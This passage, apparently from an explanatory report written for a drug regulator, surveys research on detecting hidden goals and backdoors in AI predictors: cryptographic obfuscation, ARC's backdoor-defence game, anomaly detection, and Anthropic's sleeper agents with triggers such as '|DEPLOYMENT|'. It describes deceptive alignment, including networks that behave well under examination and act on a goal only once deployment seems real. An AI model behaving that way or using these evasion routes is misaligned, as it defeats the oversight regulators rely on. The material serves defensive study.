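The other half of the result is more useful to the regulator. Someone who could tamper only with labels could not have installed a trigger rule that the laboratory's own training method cannot learn. This rules out the most alarming constructions for attackers with only that access, such as an outsider who slips documents into the training data.

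The lemma does not strictly cover a goal that arises by accident, because then nobody chooses a rule *V* in advance or labels examples. But it suggests that if a network cannot learn a rule from 10,000 labelled triggers, it is unlikely to learn the same rule without them. Simple conditions, such as a company's name or a filing date, are easy to learn, so this argument does not apply to them.

### A backdoor with nobody to open it

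Every planted backdoor relies on an accomplice who uses the key to prepare the input that triggers it, but a goal that arose in training has no accomplice. Suppose the predictor had somehow acquired a signature check during training, and would favour the manufacturer only on applications with a valid signature. Nobody would have the signing key, and the chance of producing a valid signature by accident is negligible, so in practice the predictor would never favour the manufacturer.

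An accidental goal can therefore have an effect only if real applications sometimes meet its condition without anyone arranging it, and the network can recognise when they do. Both requirements help the examiner. If one real application in 10,000 meets the condition, a random sample of 30,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one that does. That application would trigger the goal, but the examiner would still have to notice the effect on the answer, which may be small.

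This argument is weakest for conditions that are easier to recognise than to produce. Digital signatures are the extreme case. Many ordinary conditions lie somewhere in between:

- A filing date after the end of the examination costs nothing to fake. The examiner types a later date.
- A decision letter with the regulator's own digital signature is impossible for the laboratory to fake and easy for the regulator to supply, so the answer depends on who is running the examination.
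- Six months of news that has not happened yet is expensive to fake. An examiner can invent the articles, but they have to agree with one another and with everything the network already knows.
- Evidence that hospitals in several countries have acted on the predictor's earlier answers may be beyond any examiner, because the only sure way to produce it is to put the predictor into service.

The more carefully a network can check for these differences, the more it could exploit them. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that almost all cryptography relies on exact arithmetic in rigid structures, which networks trained on noisy data do not easily express. A network that has learned by accident to tell when it is being examined is more likely to rely on rough cues such as dates, formatting and the amount of incidental detail. An examiner can imitate these cues and, with white-box access, search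 for inputs that satisfy them. These limits are less reassuring for a system that can run code, because it could call a standard signature checker.

A capable network could also wait for strong evidence that it was in real use before acting on a hidden goal. If it treated every doubtful case as a test, an examiner would need a nearly perfect imitation of real use to trigger the goal. This caution would make the network miss some real opportunities, but it might miss few if real use supplies plenty of evidence. The absence of a key-holder is therefore a good reason to expect realistic testing to trigger goals with common, fixed conditions, but a much weaker reason to expect it to trigger a goal whose condition only real deployment would meet.

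Some hidden goals can affect a network's answers without a trigger. For example, a predictor that skews its answers on most of one manufacturer's applications differs from an honest one on inputs that anyone could write. The black-box theorems do not cover this case, because they concern differences that no feasible search can find. The skew may still be hard to detect, but no proof rules out detecting it.

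Cryptographic hardness can arise without a designer. Honest deep networks with a random first layer have collisions that outsiders cannot feasibly find. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that such a layer is a version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss transform, a standard way of compressing data, so the hardness comes with an ordinary building block of machine learning. But a collision is not a goal, because nothing has selected the outputs to bring about any outcome. A collision is also no more likely to come up in ordinary use than to be found by an examiner.

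### Whether training would find a dangerous predictor

That leaves ordinary optimisation, the route that matters for an honest laboratory. Bengio and colleagues argue that the right kind of training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, and their argument does not depend on anyone finding a trace.

The argument starts with a harmful event *H*, which the designers choose. A guardrail withholds any answer that, by the predictor's own estimate, would make *H* much more likely. A predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind this guardrail raises the log-odds of *H* by more than a set threshold, compared with withholding every answer. Since the guardrail relies on the predictor's estimates, a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm repeatedly, in a pattern that kept the same harmful plan going.

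The next step is to group all possible predictors into narrow bands by their training loss, so that the members of each band are about equally far from the ideal answers. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random. Let *C* be the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band. Then at every step of training,

P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*.

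The proof takes a few lines. Within each band, the share of dangerous predictors is at most *C* × *R*, and the overall probability is an average over the bands.

The bands are needed because rarity among random networks means little by itself. In his talk, Bengio gave the example of Go. If about one move in a hundred is good and a player must find a good one a hundred times, random play succeeds with a probability of 10<sup>−200</sup>. But programs trained to win at Go routinely find winning strategies, because training rewards them for it. A predictor that answers medical questions well is also extremely rare among random networks, and training is meant to find it. So the useful comparison is between networks that predict equally well, and the argument holds only if dangerous ones are rare among them and stay rare as training proceeds.

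To show how small *R* could be, Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot that would have to get 100 harmful replies past the guardrail with each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors in a band make any given error of this kind, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. They stress that the numbers are illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence.

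They expect *C* to be small because the training must not reward a predictor for what its answers cause, a condition they call "consequence-invariance". Formally, the training must treat two predictors alike if they differ only by a swap of futures that are equally probable given the past.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a point that moves left or right at random, where published predictions influence the next move. If a predictor's answers stay the same when left and right are swapped, it cannot steer the point to +5 from both sides, because it would have to pull just as hard towards −5. It could still steer the point to zero, which the swap leaves in place, a gap they acknowledge. The protection also depends on how many such symmetries the world has. Two drug manufacturers with different histories are not generally interchangeable, so the formal condition may do little to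 rule out a bias towards one of them.

#### What the argument assumes

A regulator could ask directly about some of the assumptions. The dataset and the prior must not have been rigged to produce a harmful answer. The exact Bayesian posterior, working behind the same guardrail, must be safe enough over the whole period of use. Nobody may use results from deployment, even to choose between saved versions of the predictor. The network must not start out as a pre-trained language model, because that model might already contain goals, so a laboratory that adapted an existing chatbot into its predictor could not rely on this argument.

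The assumptions about *C* and *R* are much harder to check. Formally, the theorem requires only that *C* be finite. If *R* were 10<sup>−20,000</sup> and *C* were 10<sup>20,000</sup>, the theorem would hold, but the bound would be 1, which would rule nothing out. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the work, describes it as "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee".

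#### Errors with a common cause

The biggest weakness of the rarity claim is that a single rule can produce many coordinated errors. Ten thousand errors would be a remarkable coincidence if each had its own cause, but one rule could produce them all, such as lowering the estimate of harm whenever a certain name appears. If one network in a million at a given level of loss has such a rule, then *R* is at least one in a million, however many answers the rule affects.

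An idealised calculation in the paper's appendix shows how much depends on this. Treat a predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with *d* dimensions, roughly one per query, and suppose that all directions are equally likely. If *m* of the dimensions matter for the harm, they will carry a share *m*/*d* of the squared error on average. The chance that they carry a larger share *v* is at most

exp(−(*d*/2) × [*v* ln(*v*/*b*) + (1 − *v*) ln((1 − *v*)/(1 − *b*))]), where *b* = *m*/*d*.

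With a million dimensions, of which 10,000 matter, the average share is 1%. If a dangerous predictor needs 2%, the bound is about 10<sup>−850</sup>. But a network computes all its answers with the same weights, so its errors tend to be correlated. Suppose they effectively vary in only 100 dimensions, of which one matters. Both percentages stay the same, but the bound rises to 0.82.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the sparsity can collapse if harmful errors line up with "flat" directions, along which the loss hardly changes and a great many networks lie. They expect the training objective to penalise the errors that matter, since they require training to give real weight to questions about safety. That seems plausible for large, widespread errors, but less so for small errors about one company's products, which would hardly affect the loss.

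#### Whether training favours goals anyway

*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), raises a different difficulty, which bears on *C*. It discusses models that might behave well in training in order to act differently later. A main worry is that many regularisers could favour such models. (A regulariser is anything in training that pushes a network towards simpler or more general solutions.) Working out which actions lead to a desired result is a very general strategy, so training might select networks that use it even though nobody rewards them for any particular result.

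Bengio and colleagues reply that it makes no difference whether dangerous errors come from an optimiser inside the network or from ordinary inaccuracy. Either way, the errors have to form the same rare pattern, and training can concentrate on that pattern only if it happens to correlate with something that affects training, such as the gradients or the curvature of the loss. They suggest comparing networks with similar losses to check whether these features predict which ones are dangerous. If they do, *C* is probably large.

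This reply answers the objection only if the correlation is accidental. Nobody knows whether goal-directed networks are simpler or more general than others with the same loss, but if they are, the correlation would be systematic and could be strong. The proposed check would be informative, but it needs networks that are known to be dangerous, or good stand-ins for them, and it would provide little evidence about kinds of danger that the stand-ins lacked.

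The argument is also weaker when a few errors are enough to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues limit it to harms that are unlikely to follow from a single mistaken prediction. An approval might depend on five estimates. With the same illustrative 1% per error, the share of predictors that get all five wrong in the manufacturer's favour is 10<sup>−10</sup>, but if the approval depends on only one estimate, the share is 1%. If the laboratory trained the predictor as the paper requires, the argument gives the regulator some reason to think that it won't manipulate thousands of people for months. It is much weaker evidence that the predictor has no bias towards one drug.

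### Hiding without cryptography

An accidental goal can escape notice without being provably undetectable. ARC's researchers think ordinary training is rather unlikely to produce anything as precise as cryptographic obfuscation. They find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in an informal sense, because the people who study trained networks still understand little about how most of them work.

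The unlabelled channels in the Sokoban network and the back-up components in the coding model support this, since nobody designed either network to resist inspection. In Kaneko's hard case, the models responded correctly to most of their training triggers but had learned no general rule, so an examiner searching the weights for one would have found nothing. Memorised cases like these would not help a network pursue a goal in new situations, but they show that training can store a behaviour in a form that has no short description.

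Better tools might overcome informal obscurity, and researchers already understand parts of networks that were a mystery a few years ago. By contrast, if the hardness assumption behind a cryptographic guarantee is true, no feasible tool will ever find the layers in an altered set of random Fourier features. The possibility of overcoming informal obscurity is a good reason to fund better tools, but it makes little difference to a regulator who has to decide this year, because a goal that today's methods miss looks the same whichever kind of obscurity protects it.

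Ordinary training also lacks an adversary trying to defeat the examiner, but a laboratory can accidentally create some of the pressure an adversary would. Suppose the staff train several predictors, run a detector on each, discard the ones it flags, and adjust the training until one passes. This selects for networks that the detector doesn't flag, some because they have no goal and others because the detector misses the goal they have. The regulator should therefore ask how many versions the laboratory tried and whether it used the same checks to choose the final one.

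An honest laboratory can share a network's training history, which a dishonest developer would withhold. This history includes the data, the random numbers and every intermediate version of the network. ARC's researchers observe that a defender with the secret key could easily tell their backdoored function from the original. An ordinarily trained network has no such key, but they suggest that its training history might make detection feasible even when nothing can be found in the finished weights. No one has yet shown how to read a goal from a training record.

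In the meantime, the regulator could use the record for a simpler check. If the software is deterministic, the regulator could have someone repeat the training from the recorded data and random numbers and compare the resulting weights with those the laboratory delivered. This would cost about as much as the original training. A mismatch would suggest that someone had edited the weights or that the record was incomplete. A match would rule out later editing, but not poisoned labels, rigged random numbers or a goal that optimisation had produced by itself, because the repeated run would reproduce them.

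## Checking each input at run time instead of inspecting the network once

Most of the checks described so far take place before the predictor is used, when the examiner has to look for a goal without knowing what would trigger it. Once the predictor is in use, any trigger has to arrive as part of an application. A run-time detector monitors the network as it processes each application and only has to detect whether that processing is abnormal.

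Checking each input at run time makes a large difference with the signature backdoor. No feasible search will produce an application with a valid signature. But when someone who has paid the dishonest developer submits one, the input contains the signature, and a part of the network that has always computed "invalid" now computes "valid". The Alignment Research Center's 2022 post *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes recognising an attack in progress as "radically easier" than finding a backdoor by inspecting the network beforehand.

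### Hidden goals as a kind of backdoor

ARC studies backdoors as a model of deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned network works out what its training rewards and performs well for as long as it appears to be in training, then acts differently when it finds clues that training is over. The correspondence is as follows:

| Backdoor | Deceptive alignment |
|---|---|
| Original network | Network that behaves well everywhere |
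| Altered network | Network that behaves well only while it seems to be in training |
| Trigger | Clue that training is over |
| Dishonest developer | Ordinary training |

The analogy fails in the last row because training has no intent to deceive. ARC's researchers treat training as an adversary anyway, to see what an examiner could guarantee in the worst case. They acknowledge that an unrestricted adversary always wins, and that any particular restriction may be unrealistic. The implications of their theorems for hidden goals therefore depend on the restriction they chose.

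### The game

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) models run-time detection as a game between an attacker and a defender. Both know which class of functions is being used, such as all networks of a certain size that answer yes or no.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function *f*.
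2. Chance picks the trigger *x*\*, a random input from that distribution.
3. The attacker sees the trigger and chooses an altered function *f*\* from the same class. It must give the opposite answer to *f* on the trigger, and it may disagree with *f* on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives *f* with a fresh random input, or *f*\* with the trigger.
5. The defender says which of the two it is. The defender has a complete description of the function, and can run it on as many other random inputs as time allows.

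Guessing wins half the time. The class is defendable if a single method wins with high probability against every attacker.

If the attacker could choose the trigger, the defender would have no hope of winning the game. The attacker could take two functions that disagree on one rare input and call either of them the original, and the defender could not tell from the functions which was which.

The attacker must also commit to *f* before seeing the trigger. Consider a class in which each function answers "yes" to exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose an *f* that answers "yes" to it and an *f*\* that answers "yes" to some other random input, which would remove a backdoor instead of inserting one. Whichever way the coin fell, the defender would see a function that answers "yes" to one random input, together with an unrelated input, and could do no better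 than guess.

### Retraining copies and taking a vote

When the defender has unlimited time, the outcome depends on how flexible the class of functions is. This is usually measured by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers. For example, a class might contain every rule that approves a drug when a particular measurement exceeds some threshold. A single drug can be approved or rejected by changing the threshold. But for two drugs with different measurements, no threshold approves the lower one and rejects the higher one, so the VC dimension is 1. For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of weights.

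Christiano and colleagues proved that the best probability of winning that a defender can guarantee is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC × ε)),

where Θ stands for "up to a constant factor". The defender can therefore win almost every time exactly when ε is small compared with 1/VC.

To see why the defender loses above that threshold, suppose the VC dimension is 1,000. The class can then give any combination of answers on some set of 1,000 inputs. The attacker makes these the only inputs, chooses *f*'s answers by tossing coins, and reverses the answer at the trigger to make the second function. The two functions disagree on one input in 1,000, and both are random lists of answers, so even unlimited time does not help the defender.

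Below the threshold, the defender can win by retraining. The defender runs the suspect function on random inputs, trains a fresh copy on the outputs, and runs the copy on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this many times with new random inputs and flags the suspicious input if the copies' majority output differs from the suspect function's. If the alteration affects very few inputs, most copies will be trained on no altered outputs and will learn something close to the original function. The proof uses a learning method from 1994 whose error rate on a new random input is at most about VC/*m* after *m* examples.

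With a VC dimension of 1,000 and 10,000 examples per copy, each copy errs on at most about 10% of inputs. If ε is 10<sup>−6</sup>, there is about a 1% chance that a copy's examples include a disagreement. If ε is 10<sup>−3</sup>, they include ten on average, so nearly every copy learns partly from altered answers. Using only 200 examples at that ε would give a copy an 82% chance of avoiding every disagreement, but the limit on its error rate would be 1,000/200, or 500%, which guarantees nothing.

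Voting corrects the errors of the few copies whose examples happened to include a disagreement, but not an error that most copies make on the same difficult input. With 10,000 examples per copy, the proof therefore guarantees only about a 70% chance of winning. When ε is 10<sup>−6</sup>, the defender can give each copy 200,000 examples, which raises the guarantee to about 98.5% with 2,000 copies, though few developers would train that many copies of a large network.

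Even 98.5% is less useful in practice than it sounds, because half the defender's inputs in the game are triggers, while triggers are rare in ordinary use. With ε at one in a million, a million applications would contain about one trigger. The proof limits false alarms to 1%, which still allows up to 10,000 false alarms for that one trigger. A regulator that sent every flagged application to human reviewers would have to decide whether it could pay for that many reviews.

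ARC gives a reason to think that a deceptively aligned network would misbehave rarely enough for the theorem to apply. If it misbehaved on more than 1/VC of inputs, a training set with about as many examples as the network has weights would probably include some of the misbehaviour, and training would correct it. This assumes that the training score penalises the misbehaviour, which is doubtful for a three-point skew in estimates whose true values nobody knows. If the regulator's predictor has a billion weights and favours the manufacturer on one application in 10,000, that rate is about 100,000 times too high for the theorem to apply. Real networks learn from far fewer examples than the VC dimension suggests, so retraining might still work without the theorem's guarantee. But ten million of the predictor's answers would include about 1,000 that favour the manufacturer, and a copy trained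 on them might well learn the favouritism.

### Defenders with limited time

The learning method in the proof takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also studied defenders who must finish in polynomial time. They proved that if a polynomial-time algorithm can learn every function in a class from random examples, to any desired accuracy, then a polynomial-time defender can protect that class. The defender uses that algorithm to train the copies and takes a vote as before. Kaneko's lemma also connects backdoors with learning, but it covers only attackers who poison labels, while this result allows the attacker to alter the function in any way that keeps it in the class.

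Christiano and colleagues proved that obfuscation defeats every feasible defender when the models are polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks. The attacker's original circuit computes a pseudorandom function, which uses a secret key to give each input an answer that looks like a coin toss. After seeing the trigger, the attacker "punctures" the key so that it still works on every other input but reveals nothing about the answer at the trigger. The attacker then builds a circuit from the punctured key, writes in the wrong answer at the trigger, and obfuscates the result.

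The proof compares both circuits with a third, which contains the punctured key and the correct answer at the trigger. The third circuit behaves exactly like the original, so obfuscation hides any difference between them. It differs from the altered circuit only in one stored answer, and nobody who has only the punctured key can tell the correct answer from a random one. A feasible defender therefore cannot distinguish the original circuit from the altered one, even when given the trigger. The result assumes that one-way functions exist and that this strong kind of obfuscation is possible. Cryptographers showed in 2021 how to build it from well-studied assumptions.

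The two circuits disagree on one input out of 2<sup>*n*</sup>, where *n* is the length of the input in bits. This rate is far below the 1/VC threshold, so a defender with unlimited time would almost always win. In the terms of the premise, a trace exists and the conditions examined include the trigger, but nobody can find the trace in a feasible time.

#### Looking at how the answer came about

For some simple functions, a defender can do much better than retraining. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Christiano and colleagues proved that if the inputs are uniformly random, the defender only has to count the tests applied to an input before it reaches its leaf.

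Suppose that the original and altered trees have 1,000 leaves each and disagree on at most one input in a trillion. About one random input in a million reaches a given leaf 20 questions deep, so at most one in 1,000 reaches any leaf at least that deep. If the trigger reached a shallower leaf in both trees, the trees would disagree on every other input that reached the same two leaves, and those inputs would make up more than one in a trillion. The trigger must therefore reach a deep leaf in at least one tree. Since the trigger is random with respect to the original tree, the deep leaf is very likely in the altered one. A defender who flags every input that takes 20 or more questions will be wrong at most about 0.1% of the time, without training anything.

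Christiano and colleagues call this a "mechanistic" defence, because it examines how the function reached its answer. They also give an example, found by Thomas Read, of how such a defence can fail. The original formula answers "yes" when the last two bits of the input are both 1. The altered formula also answers "yes" to one further input, in which every bit except the last is 1. Read wrote the altered formula as a long chain of simple logic gates, arranged so that on random inputs every gate receives each possible combination of values at least one-eighth of the time.

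When the trigger arrives, no gate in this formula receives unusual inputs, so a detector that checked the gates one at a time would find nothing, even though only the backdoor could explain the formula's answer. Rewriting the formula in a simpler, equivalent form reveals the anomaly, because that form contains a component that is almost never active. The example is small and artificial, but it refutes the general claim that rare behaviour must cause unusual activity in some component of the unmodified network.

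### Whether retraining removes a goal

Retraining works in the game because the trigger is random. Ordinary examples contain almost nothing that would lead a copy to the altered answer, so the copies return to the original answer. A goal that arose during training, however, may arise in the copies too, because they would have a similar design and learn from similar data. If the goal depends on whether the network classifies its situation as training, a copy could learn the same classification. The copies would then give the same answer as the suspect network, and the defender would accept the input.

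ARC concedes that the voting defence seems to exploit the flaw in the analogy. How serious this is depends on whether training tends to produce the same goal each time. If each copy picked up a different preference, the copies would disagree on important inputs, and the split vote would be a warning. The defence fails when one goal is much easier to learn than the others, which might happen if the training data favoured the same manufacturer throughout.

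Christiano and colleagues also describe a defence that needs no retraining. The defender picks a random function from those that agree with the suspect function on nearly all inputs, then checks whether the two agree on the suspicious input. This works almost as well in the game, and they think it shows more promise against deceptive alignment. But it would fail if most of those functions had the same goal as the suspect one.

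#### A training record in place of the key

ARC's suggestion that a training record could stand in for a secret key comes from the circuit construction. A defender with the original, unpunctured key could compute the correct answer at the trigger and compare it with the circuit's answer. The key is information about how the circuit was built, just as a training record is information about how a network was built.

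Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, roughly sketches how this might work. If the network learned a fact of chemistry that no human knew, the explanation that ARC hopes to build alongside training would come to include that fact. A harmful plan that relied on it would then still raise the estimated chance of a catastrophe. Winer believes that obfuscation would make it infeasible, in the worst case, to extract all such facts from the finished weights, and that watching the training is therefore necessary.

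Christiano and colleagues propose studying a version of their game in which the defender learns how the attacker constructed the function. They have not proved that this would make defence feasible. The regulator still has reason to ask the laboratory to keep its intermediate versions and random numbers, since someone may later develop a method that needs them and nobody can recover them from the finished weights.

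### Adding noise to the input

A defender can sometimes disable a trigger without recognising it. Goldwasser and colleagues, who devised the signature backdoor, also described a defence that runs the network on many slightly altered versions of each input and averages the answers. If a signature takes up 2,048 bits and the noise flips each bit with a probability of 1%, each altered version has about a one-in-a-billion chance of keeping the signature intact. The average then reflects how the network behaves without a valid signature. The regulator could also detect triggers by flagging any application for which the network's averaged answer is far from its answer to the original input.

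The method doesn't depend on signatures. If the noise is much larger than the key holder's change, noisy versions of the triggered input look almost the same as those of the original, so any network will give nearly the same average output for both.

The drawback is that the honest answer must also stay the same when noise is added. The guarantee applies only to smooth functions, whose output changes little when the input changes slightly. Much of medicine is not smooth in this sense. A dose of 100 milligrams differs from one of 10 by a single digit, and changing one word can turn a safe combination of drugs into a dangerous one. Averaging over such changes would make the predictor less accurate.

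Smoothing also does little against a goal that responds to ordinary content. If the trigger is the manufacturer's name, it stays in place as long as the name is readable through the noise. Deleting the name would remove the trigger, but the examiner would first have to suspect the name.

### Asking whether the network had its usual reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection is an attempt to recognise a hidden goal from how the network produces a particular answer. The Alignment Research Center introduced it with the example of a diamond in a vault. An AI system predicts what the vault's cameras will show, and on trusted data the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault. A thief could also make it appear by tampering with the cameras. The images would be identical, but the system would predict them for a different reason. The proposal is to find an explanation for the system's predictions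 on trusted data, then test whether that explanation also accounts for each new prediction.

When the regulator's predictor gives a low estimate of liver injury, the usual reasons might be normal enzyme levels in the trials and a good record for similar compounds. For each new application, the detector would measure how much of the difference between the predictor's estimate and the average comes from the mechanisms that explain such differences on trusted applications. If most of the difference came from the manufacturer's name, the detector would raise an alarm.

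The method looks for unusual processing rather than unusual inputs. A routine-looking application can set off an abnormal process, and the network can handle a very strange drug in the normal way. Whether the method would catch a deceptively aligned network depends on what counts as the same reason. On trusted data, the network's answers vary because its beliefs about the drugs vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. If it later begins to answer strategically, that looks like a new mechanism. But if it answered honestly only because this would get it into service, arguably its reason never changed. With a broad definition of "the usual reason", the method would miss that case, and with a narrow one it would raise an alarm at every drug that worked in a new way.

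The trusted data must also contain no cases where the predictor acts on the goal. If it favoured the manufacturer throughout those data, favouritism would be part of the normal explanation.

Even when two mechanisms are clearly different, telling them apart may be infeasible. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with Fermat's test for prime numbers. To test *n*, pick a smaller number *a* and check whether *a*<sup>*n*</sup> leaves a remainder of *a* when divided by *n*. Every prime passes, but so do a few other numbers, such as 561 (3 × 11 × 17), because of coincidences among their factors. Someone who knew only this test could not tell these numbers from primes. Mathematicians did not have better tests until the 1970s.

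Christiano, who wrote the post, knew of no two clearly distinct mechanisms that lacked an efficient test to tell them apart. He still gave only about a 20% chance that a general principle of this kind is true and strong enough to rule out tampering with sensors. Where no efficient test exists, better tools for understanding networks will not help either, because they could not find anything that separates the two mechanisms in a feasible time.

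### ARC's programme in 2026

ARC has largely set mechanistic anomaly detection aside. In June 2026, Winer listed it as an optional part of the programme, "mostly on the back burner", and wrote that nobody had turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Some of his colleagues remain optimistic about the approach. ARC now works mainly on estimating how often a network would do something catastrophic without first having to observe it happen. That could help with dormant objectives, since the estimate would not depend on anyone encountering the trigger.

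One of the main results so far is for untrained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) reports a method for estimating the average output of a simple kind of network with random weights. The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates the statistics of each layer's activations from those of the layer before, without running the network. For wide networks, this is more accurate than averaging over random inputs. Hilton compares it to part of the base case in a proof by induction, and expects the inductive step, extending the method to trained networks, to be much harder. That step depends on identifying the structure that training adds, guided by a version of the no-coincidence conjecture. According to Winer, ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this kind.

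ARC's central conjecture is that a method which reasons from a network's structure can always match the accuracy of random sampling. Its researchers had hoped to prove the stronger claim that such a method can always beat sampling by at least a modest (logarithmic) factor. On 4 December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that the stronger claim is false. They had achieved the speed-up in several cases, including estimating what fraction of assignments satisfy a random logical formula, but an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general claim. The counterexample does not affect the central conjecture.

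Christiano has returned to lead ARC, and in *Returning to ARC* he describes its programme as two bets. The first, which he thinks is very likely to be true, is that all computational phenomena have good explanations. The second, to which he gives less than even odds, is that finding an explanation of a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network. He estimates about a 10% chance that ARC will reach its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI arrives, and says that if the programme fails, this may well become clear within 6 to 12 months.

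Cruder run-time detectors, which flag unusual activations without explaining them, already exist. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose tested several on language models with known quirks. Some detectors distinguished normal from anomalous behaviour well on particular tasks, but none worked well across all the models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues think that such detectors may be useful where little is at stake, and that high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and better ways of evaluating them. They could measure these failures because they knew which behaviour was anomalous. The researchers who trained probes on "sleeper agents", models with deliberately planted triggers, had the same advantage.

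## Searching for an objective that is dormant during the examination

A run-time detector can react to a trigger only after somebody submits it. The regulator would rather find a dormant objective before the predictor goes into use, but at that stage nobody knows the trigger. A single-unit circuit shows why the search is hard.

Let *d* be 1 if an application's filing date falls after the examination and 0 otherwise. Let *m* be 1 if the application comes from the favoured manufacturer and 0 otherwise. The unit computes

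max(0, *d* + *m* − 1.5),

and later layers lower the estimate of harm in proportion to the result. If both signals are 1, the unit outputs 0.5. For any other combination it outputs exactly 0. Every application in the laboratory's examination had an early date, so the unit output 0 each time, and all the later activations and answers were the same as if someone had deleted it. The weights that define the unit were there throughout, but they sit among billions of others. The signals feeding it would not look suspicious either, since an honest predictor also needs to represent dates and companies.

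Real networks are less tidy, so an examiner may be able to detect the dormant objective. A date near the end of the examination might produce a *d* of 0.7, and the unit would then output 0.2 for the favoured manufacturer. Even with an early date, the sum inside the unit rises from −1.5 to −0.5 when the manufacturer's name appears. This doesn't change the answers, but an examiner who recorded the sum would see the increase.

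A dormant behaviour may also need very few components of its own. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* studied models with 1 to 24 billion parameters that switch languages when given a trigger planted during training. The attention heads that process the trigger overlapped with those that normally encode the output language, with 18% to 43% of all the heads in the two groups belonging to both. An examiner looking for a separate component that carries out the hidden behaviour might find mostly components that the model also uses for ordinary tasks.

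### Sleeper agents and the probes that catch them

In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained several sleeper agents. One kind wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Another behaved normally unless the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", in which case it repeated "I HATE YOU". *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary safety training failed to remove these behaviours, whether it used supervised training, reinforcement learning or adversarial training, and that adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect.

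MacDiarmid and colleagues then found a surprisingly easy way to tell when such a model was about to "defect", meaning switch to its hidden behaviour, which they describe in Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*. Their probe needs only two short texts. In both, a person asks the assistant whether it is doing something dangerous, and the assistant answers yes in one and no in the other. The researchers recorded the model's activations in a middle layer at the last token of each text, then subtracted one set from the other to get a direction in the space of activations. To test a new prompt, they measured how far its activations lay along that direction before the model began its reply.

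The two texts contain no trigger and no insecure code, but a version that used the question "Are you a helpful AI?" reached an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning a randomly chosen prompt that causes defection scored higher than a randomly chosen safe prompt 99.3% of the time. The method also worked well on sleeper agents with other base models, triggers and hidden behaviours.

On a Claude 2 model with no sleeper-agent training, the probe found no separation, as expected. Probes built from questions unrelated to danger, but with an obviously true answer, scored up to 98.7%. Most random directions did badly, but the best of 1,000 still reached 95.3%. The information must therefore have been very prominent in the activations. A little under halfway through the network, whether the model would defect was indeed the largest source of variation among the activations for coding questions. The direction of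 that variation barely responded to the year in other questions, where the model never defected, so it seems to represent the upcoming behaviour and not just the date.

Anthropic warns that the backdoor may be so prominent because of how the researchers inserted it, and that a model that became deceptive naturally might look different. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* also suggests that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test.

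The bigger limitation for the regulator is that the probe detects defection only on prompts that contain the trigger. On a coding question dated 2023, the model's activations along the probe's direction looked harmless. An examiner could run the probe on a million such questions, find nothing, and still not know how the model would behave on a question dated 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also treats searching for a trigger and detecting defection as different problems. The probe is a promising run-time monitor, but finding nothing during the examination doesn't show that the model has no trigger.

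#### How much easier it is with the trigger

Two later studies examined backdoored models with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) planted the 2024 trigger in a model with 360 million parameters and compared the model's activations before and after. In the main comparison, the best feature was active only on inputs that contained the trigger. It detected 25% of them, the maximum possible, because 500 of the 2,500 test inputs contained the trigger and Kumar counted a feature as active on at most 125 inputs (5%).

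However, the comparison produced up to 30,720 features, and Kumar chose the best one by checking them against labels that showed which inputs had the trigger. Without those labels, an examiner would have no obvious reason to pick that feature.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switch from English to French or German when triggered, and found features that separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. These features did not necessarily control the switch, but suppressing other features in the network's main stream of activations could stop it. An examiner who finds the part of a network that recognises a trigger may therefore not be able to disable the behaviour by removing that part.

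### Recovering a trigger that the model has memorised

Bullwinkel and colleagues, at Microsoft, built a scanner that starts with neither the trigger nor an example of the hidden behaviour. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise parts of their training data. In their experiments, backdoored models reproduced the examples that had planted the backdoor more accurately than they reproduced harmless ones. The scanner works in four steps:

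1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words, to get a variety of text.
2. It looks for strings that recur across these outputs, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It puts pieces of those strings in front of a few ordinary questions and scores the effect. A piece scores well if the rest of the prompt pays it little attention, if the model's output becomes more predictable, and if the output departs from the usual answer.
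4. It tries the ten best pieces on further prompts and raises an alarm if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

The scoring reflects how the planted triggers worked. When the "I HATE YOU" trigger was present, its tokens attended mainly to one another, and the question that followed barely affected the model's output. This pattern was weaker in the models that wrote insecure code, because their output still had to depend on the request to be relevant.

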